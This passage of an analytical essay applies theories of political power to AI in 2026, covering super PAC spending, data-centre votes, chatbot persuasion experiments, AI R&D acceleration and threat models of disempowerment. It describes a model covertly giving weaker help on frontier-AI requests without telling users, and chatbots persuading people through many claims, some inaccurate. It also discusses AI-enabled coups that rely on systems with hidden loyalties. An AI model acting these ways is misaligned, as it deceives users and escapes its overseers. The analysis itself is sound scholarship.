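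The two networks' largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat a critic, but the winner was not an industry ally. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found that the industry groups aimed to punish lawmakers who push for state rules, so the spending may still have frightened other legislators.

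The industry did worse in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina, its most expensive competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that industry groups had failed while safety groups "won big", and that members of Congress would now fear the industry's money less.

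Hashim is right about the industry's losses but too generous to Public First. Four of the five Republicans that Gage lists as its general-election candidates lost, one of them in a Florida district to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. The perfect record of the other two pro-regulation groups is also less impressive than it looks, because one senator was on both lists and nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI network paid for the advertisements.

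Money can also buy influence without deciding a race. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of Leading the Future's spending went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains this as a way to reward loyalty and improve a group's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A safe incumbent who gets help may remember it when a bill comes up, so election results are a poor measure of what that spending achieved.

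Voters did not necessarily know what the AI super PACs' spending was for. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", though neither message had anything to do with AI.

The industry also had plenty of slack left. Leading the Future still had over $20 million when the campaign ended, and the whole $72.3 million was less than Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure each day. A few lost races do not show how the companies would fare if they thought a law threatened their survival.

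### Opposition to data centres

Ordinary residents had their clearest success against data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of the 41 local measures on the November ballot, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Democrats ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies in more than 130 federal and state races.

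Olson's theory helps to explain why this succeeded. The noise, the demand for water and the risk of higher electricity bills fall on people who live near one another, which makes each of them more willing to attend a meeting. They face the same project at the same time, like the residents of the Hill in New Haven who stopped the metal houses. Supporting a ballot measure also takes little effort, since supporters have to vote but do not need to raise $50 million.

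The score of 40 out of 41 overstates the strength of opposition nationwide. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organised, and builders can move to places where nobody has. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) maps 76 large AI sites in operation worldwide and 20 under construction, and lists eight projects that opponents had contested, blocked or stopped. Many states still offer data centres tax breaks.

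Lindblom would have expected officials to side with the builders, and some did. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* quotes Trump saying that communities rejecting data centres will end up "backwards and poor". Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory would slow construction, though Reuters also mentioned doubts about financing and whether AI spending would pay off. Hashim adds that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoriums that might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

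A fall in share prices is the kind of automatic punishment that Lindblom described. Whether it changes policy will depend on what the new Congress and the state governments do in 2027. The local votes show that the threat of lost investment has limits. A finished data centre employs few people for its size, so a town that rejects one may lose tax revenue but few permanent jobs.

Lindblom's argument does not quite cover cases in which business leaders want to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that some leaders of frontier companies had called for a slowdown and that Trump resisted it because he feared China would gain an advantage. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin 2026), Trump threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. The government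 was defending investment against some of the people who were supposed to make it, so a safety-minded executive cannot count on the privileged position of business when asking for restraint.

### Unions, attorneys general, courts and the FTC

In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "countervailing power" for the strength that develops in opposition to a powerful group, as when workers form a union to face a large employer. Unions are effective opponents because their members pay dues and can stop work together. Video-game performers went on strike in July 2024 and a year later won a contract that requires employers to get their consent before making digital copies of them. The studios needed the performers' work, which gave the performers leverage that most people affected by AI lack.

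State attorneys general already have staff and legal authority, so they can act for people who have not organised. OpenAI made safety commitments before the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its restructuring to go ahead in October 2025. This is better evidence of power than the letter from 40 attorneys general against the moratorium, because the letter was only one of many pressures on the Senate, whereas OpenAI could not easily have restructured over the two officials' objections.

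A nonprofit can sue without first persuading millions of people to contribute. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. Those laws require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so it is difficult to base a claim on a future catastrophe that would harm everyone. The suit has not yet restricted the companies, but it may draw attention to their leaders' warnings even if it fails.

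In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI's possible harms to consumers. Austin doubts that it represents the public. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of a voluntary safety accord between the White House and the companies, revealed the inquiry the next morning, and joined the president's AI task force days later. An official at the agency said the United States "absolutely" had to win the race for superintelligence. The inquiry could uncover real abuses, but it could also let the administration punish companies that agree to slow down, and the evidence so far fits both possibilities.

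### What the public wants and what it has got

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table lists other surveys, which asked about particular policies. Austin cites the first three, and AIAIAI.FYI cites the last.

| Position | Share of Americans | Result by early December 2026 |
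|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | A voluntary accord, but no federal law |
| A pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% | No national pause; bans, moratoriums or other limits in over 30 localities |
| Immediate federal regulation | 57% | No federal law on frontier developers |
| No AI data centre in the local area | 71% | Voters took this side in 40 of 41 local measures |

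The same public got much more of what it wanted from local ballots than from Washington, partly because a local measure needs only a majority of those who vote, while a federal law must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the president's signature. Gilens and Page's figures suggest that it is normal for the public not to get what it wants from Washington. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. Most of the AI proposals also can't be counted as defeats yet, because people have wanted them for much less than four years.

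Polls can make public demand look firmer than it is. Respondents give up nothing by favouring a pause, and pollsters do not tell them what the country would have to give up. The September poll also found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many people who want regulation may not trust the politicians responsible for it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). It has some popular support. Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a survey reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact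 How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The bill has not become law, and in November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

Hashim expects a less sweeping law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks it has become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. He does not think AI decided most people's votes. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but voters can say that about several issues without having changed their vote over any of them. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the result as a vote for guardrails. This reading suits her, as a Democratic congresswoman with her own AI bill. But if enough of her colleagues believe it, it may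 affect policy whether or not it is true, which is how Truman thought potential groups exert influence.

### Alliances that change with the issue

Pluralists hoped that people who oppose one another on one issue would need one another on the next. Public opinion on the speed of AI development gives this hope some support, since 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If the two parties are the same size, Rae and Taylor's index of cross-cutting is about 0.48, close to its practical maximum of 0.5. If 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans had held that view, the index would be 0.18. Among the public, at least, party and opinion on AI's speed cut across each other about as much as they can.

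The organised groups also change allies. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how the backlash against AI has put Sanders, a socialist senator, on the same side as Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Republican and Democratic attorneys general joined forces against the moratorium. Anthropic and the teachers' unions have both funded groups that want tighter rules, but Anthropic needs many data centres, and much of the populist movement wants to stop them.

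Unions are divided as well. Construction unions want the work of building data centres. The American Federation of Teachers backs Guardrails Alliance, but it also runs a training programme for which Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to provide $23 million.

These shifting alliances have been much better at blocking proposals than at writing laws. They defeated the moratorium and many data centres because their members could oppose them for different reasons. To pass a law on frontier AI, supporters must agree on what it should require, who should enforce it and whether it should replace state laws. Irwin and colleagues expect the new Democratic majority to split over AI for much the same reason, since the Democrats who won are a varied group with no settled view of what to do about it.

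## Who sets the agenda and controls information

The cases so far, from the New Haven school decisions to the data-centre ballots, concern issues that people were already disputing. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power also affects which issues people get to dispute. They imagined a professor who dislikes a long-standing policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing, perhaps for fear of looking disloyal. The minutes would show no conflict, so a researcher who studied only decisions would find no sign of power.

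### Power over the agenda

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined "nondecision-making" as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They also warned that if researchers make the common assumption that everyone who takes part in a decision has some power over it, they will find widely dispersed power wherever they look. By that standard, even a farmer who sells 0.001 per cent of the wheat has power over its price.

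Bachrach and Baratz themselves defined power narrowly. A has power over B only if the two want different things and B gives in for fear of losing something more valuable. B must therefore know what A wants. If A leaves B no choice, for example by manipulating B, they called it force instead.

Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that "nondecision" covers two things. Somebody may covertly keep an issue off the agenda, or an institution may have a general bias that nobody in particular maintains. The professor might be silent because the dean threatened him, or because nobody at that university ever speaks up.

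Dahl looked for open conflicts, and Bachrach and Baratz added suppressed ones. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power prevents conflict altogether by shaping what people want, so that they never have a grievance. This is even harder to test, because a researcher has to work out what people would otherwise have wanted. *Power and luck*, an article Lukes co-wrote, discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's problem of how to tell the powerful from the lucky, which is much like the problem of Dahl's chameleon.

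### Two steel towns

Matthew Crenson tried to observe a nondecision in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control it in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

Crenson's explanation was that one company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. U.S. Steel hardly had to act, because its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue of air pollution. When they did raise it, the company's executives avoided taking a side. Crenson also found, from interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

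Pluralists such as Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger replied that too many things fail to happen in any city for anyone to study them all, and that a researcher needs evidence before attributing any of them to someone's power. The people of Gary might also have understood the danger and cared more about their jobs.

The comparison with East Chicago partly answers this by giving a rough idea of what Gary might have done without a single dominant employer. But Gary also had a stronger party organisation, so U.S. Steel may not have caused all of the thirteen-year delay. Crenson made it plausible that a company can delay an issue without lobbying, but two towns are too few to determine how much of the delay U.S. Steel caused.

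### Decisions inside an AI lab

An AI lab decides what to train, which abilities to hold back and how its model treats different requests, often before anyone outside knows there is something to decide. Bachrach and Baratz wrote long before such companies existed, so applying their argument here is an inference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes several such choices. The two products launched on 9 June 2026 and share the same model weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small number of vetted partners.

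A further safeguard caused the dispute that Konwinski criticised. According to the original wording, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) and since replaced by Anthropic, Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier models, such as building the systems that train them, and this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would reduce the help by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model. Requests about cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, went openly to a weaker model.

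Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain fewer than one affected request on average. A tester who came across one would still have to recognise that the answer had been deliberately weakened.

The company's stated reason was fear of speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that objections began within hours. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research, which would increase its lead.

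Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limits visible. In a statement Willison quotes, it explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and allowed a quicker launch with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see the switch.

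The hidden version was manipulation by Bachrach and Baratz's definition, because users could not give in to or resist a limit they did not know they had met. The visible version is an open refusal, and a user can respond by going to a competitor. But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction as legitimate in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but called hiding it a serious mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Konwinski thought the deeper problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and the reversal did not change that.

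The episode is an imperfect example of a nondecision because Anthropic itself published the policy, though deep in a 319-page document. Outsiders were then able to force a change within two days. Before the launch, the company had shown its own models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them about the plan, but the public first learned of the plan from the system card.

This case does not show how many unpublished policies exist, and the pluralists' demand for evidence applies here too. Users complained about Claude's performance in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it does not purposely degrade its models. Users had no published policy to cite and no easy way to check that claim.

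A better check would copy Crenson's comparison. Testers could send a model two sets of equally difficult requests, only one of which looked like work for a competing lab, and compare the answers. Evaluators with inside access could learn more, although a lab may limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from a report by the evaluator METR.

### How well chatbots persuade

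Lukes's argument also bears on alternative sources of information, which Dahl includes among his eight guarantees because people need them to form their own preferences. If people rely on a chatbot to explain politics, its developer might be able to influence what they want, but only if the chatbot can change their minds.

Three large sets of experiments found that chatbots can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 models arguing with British adults about 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested short conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,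 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters.

Both British teams asked people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and compared those a chatbot had tried to persuade with a control group.

| Experiments | Participants | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of the effect left after a month, for one model |
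| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Voters in three countries | Larger than political advertising usually achieves | About a third left after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 in the tests of political attitudes | 12.9 points among those who answered again later | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The 1.9-point figure is a change in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The human persuaders' effect had become undetectable by then, so AI was still ahead, but only slightly.

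Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 British experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In the 2026 study, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

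The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. Automated checks in the 2025 British experiments rated 81 per cent of them accurate, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts. Errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

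Some of this influence extends to behaviour. In one 2026 experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect when participants made another donation decision about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

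### From experiments to public opinion

These experiments show that a model can persuade paid participants when a researcher instructs it to, but not that any developer has steered public opinion. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than many people would choose to discuss politics with an AI. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects may differ in real campaigns.

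To show that a developer had steered opinion, a researcher would need to find that its users' views shifted after it changed the model, and shifted more than the views of people using rival models. Otherwise, opinion might already have been moving in the direction the developer wanted, and the developer would only have been lucky, in Barry's sense.

The closest real case falls well short of this. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. A single change inside the company had altered political answers for many people at once, but nobody showed that it altered their opinions. Users noticed the change quickly because it was so clumsy, but they might miss a subtler one.

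A chatbot can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots made less accurate factual claims when supporting right-wing positions, even when instructed to stay truthful. This looks more like Debnam's general bias than covert control, though right-wing voters might reasonably object to either.

Developers might gain influence even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. The 2025 British experiments suggest a limit to that influence. The researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A campaign that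 a leading lab turned away could therefore build its own persuasive model, though probably a weaker one.

### Whether rival chatbots are separate sources

Dahl's guarantee of alternative sources of information is mainly about who controls them. In *On Democracy* he asked for sources that neither the government nor any other single political group controls. Rival chatbots can meet that test even if they usually agree, because one can answer a question that another refuses. A researcher whose question Fable 5 refused could ask a competitor's model.

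Agreement between models matters more when the aim is to catch mistakes. Labs train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. Anthropic lists both among the training data for Fable 5. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

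A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If n sources are equally reliable and the correlation between any two sources' errors is r, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five chatbots with a correlation of 0.2 between them count as about 2.8 independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, five count as about 1.7, and even a thousand would count as no more than two. These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation for political questions, and Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent is a different quantity.

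Rival models do differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from four labs in arguments about immigration and the minimum wage, and found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. Accuracy also varied widely between models in both sets of British experiments. But models that differ in persuasiveness may still share a viewpoint, and competing chatbots help only people who consult more than one. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may learn more from a newspaper or an expert than from four other chatbots, as long as the journalist or expert did not rely on a chatbot too.

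## What happens when advantages accumulate and human labour matters less

Rival labs, campaign groups and news sources can restrain one another only while resources are spread among several groups. That could change in two ways. One company or country might turn a lead in AI capability into money, compute and influence so easily that it got far ahead of the rest. Or those in charge might come to need far fewer workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and so have little to lose if those people refused to cooperate.

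### How a lead could widen

AI can do some of the research that produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop: better systems add to a lab's effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems still. Whether this favours the leader depends on how strongly capability affects its own growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines an equation that economists often use for such loops:

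dA/dt = kAᵇ

A is capability, k is a constant, and b (Ord's r) sets how much growth speeds up as capability rises. Dividing the growth rate, kAᵇ, by A gives the percentage growth rate, kAᵇ⁻¹. If b is 1, two labs with the same k grow at the same percentage rate, so a leader with twice its rival's capability stays twice as capable. If b is below 1, the more capable lab grows more slowly in percentage terms, and its relative lead shrinks. If b is above 1, it grows faster in percentage terms, and its relative lead widens.

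Suppose the leader has a capability of 2 and the follower 1, and choose k so that the follower needs exactly a year to reach 2.

- With b = ½, the solution is √A(t) = √A(0) + kt/2, and k is about 0.83. After nine months the leader is at 2.98 and the follower at 1.72, so the leader is 1.73 times as capable instead of twice.
- With b = 2, the solution is A(t) = A(0) / (1 − kA(0)t), and k is 0.5. After nine months the leader is at 8 and the follower at 1.6, so the leader is five times as capable.

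In the second case the leader's capability would become infinite after twelve months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Ord argues that such growth would also require the time taken to design, train and test each new system to shrink towards zero. Ord shows that if growth instead follows A log A, capability rises faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. The leader would still pull away, because the percentage growth rate rises with capability.

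In both worked examples, the follower retraces the leader's path exactly one year later, whatever the value of b, because each lab's growth depends only on its own capability. A steady lag in months therefore doesn't show whether b is above or below 1, and it can hide a growing gap in capability. The lag between open-weight and closed models was about five months in the case of Zhipu's hacking-capable model. If the best models double in capability every six months, a five-month lag makes the leader 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If they double every three months, the leader is 3.2 times as capable.

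The equation also leaves out copying. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to national economies and names copying as the best objection. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model was enough to make similar systems easier to build, and anyone who buys access to a model can train another one on its answers. Trade is a further obstacle, because a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the rest traded with one another. It would first need more than half of world output.

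A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace. If the leader were progressing a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals would not start copying a hundred times faster. Forethought considered a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still found it "strikingly plausible" that one could.

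A lab can make copying harder by keeping its best model for its own use. It would still need chips, electricity and permission to build, all of which other people control. In Dahl's terms, b above 1 would mean that capability converts quickly into more capability. The equation does not measure how quickly capability converts into legal authority or public support.

### What Anthropic's acceleration reveals about b

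The best outside evidence on the speed of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), these members would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

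The benchmark evidence comes from an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR offered two explanations for the drop, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

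METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck to progress, though AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

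It is tempting to conclude that b must be above 1, since growth sped up as capability rose. But k may have risen too. Suppose capability rises by a factor F, the percentage growth rate by a factor G, and k by a factor K. Then:

b = 1 + ln(G/K) / ln F

METR's central estimate makes G about 2. If F is 10, a value chosen for illustration, then b is 1.3 if k stayed the same, exactly 1 if k doubled because the lab had more compute and staff, and 0.7 if k quadrupled. METR ruled out compute growing faster than before, but it was still growing, and the five largest labs' combined compute roughly quadrupled during 2025. The same doubling of speed is therefore consistent with a lead that widens, holds or shrinks.

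Automation may also change b. In a standard model that Ord discusses, b is 1 − β when a fixed number of people do the research, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, b becomes 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add, allowing for duplicated work. Automation therefore raises b by λ, and b exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.7, for example, b is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9.

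Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. That takes four to nine times as much research labour, because researchers also need compute for experiments. She puts the necessary speed-up at around tenfold by now, because the easier ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If these figures are roughly right, most of the extra labour is going into overcoming bottlenecks. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each improvement in AI adds more labour.

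The amount of code produced is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, argued that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling.

OpenAI's figures measure something different again. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates for research tasks that staff delegated to AI agents:

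| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices by people. The agents' abilities were also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. If all the stages of research have to advance together, the slowest may limit the speed of the whole. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it expected overall progress to lag behind such measures.

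### What Anthropic redacted

The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among this evidence. Those are close to the numbers an outsider would need to estimate b. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

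Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since knowing which methods work is a large part of a lab's lead. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report, but suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

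An earlier disclosure gives some reason not to rely on the company's word alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but a regulator deciding whether to act would have wanted the detail in the private version.

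### When refusal stops working

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's commanders would not fire on them. But unions called a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay him. He gave up within a week. Dahl's theory depends on people being able to impose sanctions like these, and three arguments published in 2025 suggest that AI could remove that ability.

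Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the broadest one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It needs no coup and no rebellious machine, and has four main premises:

- Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them, as well as because people vote and choose what to buy.
- AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
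- Competition will push companies and states to make the substitution, even if many of those involved would rather not.
- Losses of influence reinforce one another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could gradually and permanently lose control of their institutions. The premise about competition is the easiest to believe, because a firm that keeps expensive staff will struggle against one that does not. The premise that AI will replace people in nearly all roles is much less certain. People may insist on human judges or nurses even when a machine does the work well, and laws can require them. The last premise describes a tendency that voters might resist if they notice it early enough, while they still have influence.

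In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the motives of the powerful and compare AI with oil. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, whereas one funded by oil can neglect them. Drago and Laine expect AI to do most work more cheaply than people, which would lower the return on investing in people. They assume that states and companies will invest where returns are highest. Citizens would then have less leverage to demand a share of the wealth.

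The comparison with oil states is useful but does not prove that AI would have the same effect. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the proceeds. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed many countries over long periods and found little sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, but an AI economy might not, so it could turn out better or worse than the history of oil suggests.

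Drago and Laine would prefer AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, supports this aim but doubts that it is politically feasible. In chess, a person working with a computer outperformed a computer alone for only a short time. AI companies expect to earn more from agents that work independently, and governments will be reluctant to spread a technology they could no longer control. Leicht adds that many citizens might prefer a cash payment or an undemanding job to a constant reminder that a machine is overtaking them.

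Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They observe that anyone seizing power has needed many people's help, as Kapp did. If AI could do enough military and administrative work, a small group would need fewer helpers. For a coup to succeed, the systems would also have to obey that group, either openly or through loyalties their builders had hidden, or the group would need access to far better AI than anyone else had. The rest of society would also have to fail to notice or respond in time.

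A coup of this kind requires all of these conditions, so removing any one would help prevent it. If several suppliers offered comparable AI, exclusive access would be harder to get, which is one reason a large b would be dangerous. Dahl thought that civilian rule in countries with large armies depended on what soldiers believed about obeying civilians. If the army were made up of machines, civilian rule would depend on what developers had trained them to do and on who could change that training. This last point is an inference from Dahl, and such training might protect civilian rule better or worse than soldiers' beliefs do.

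### Reasons to think people will keep leverage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this would take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations change to use it. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think many people will move into jobs that involve controlling it.

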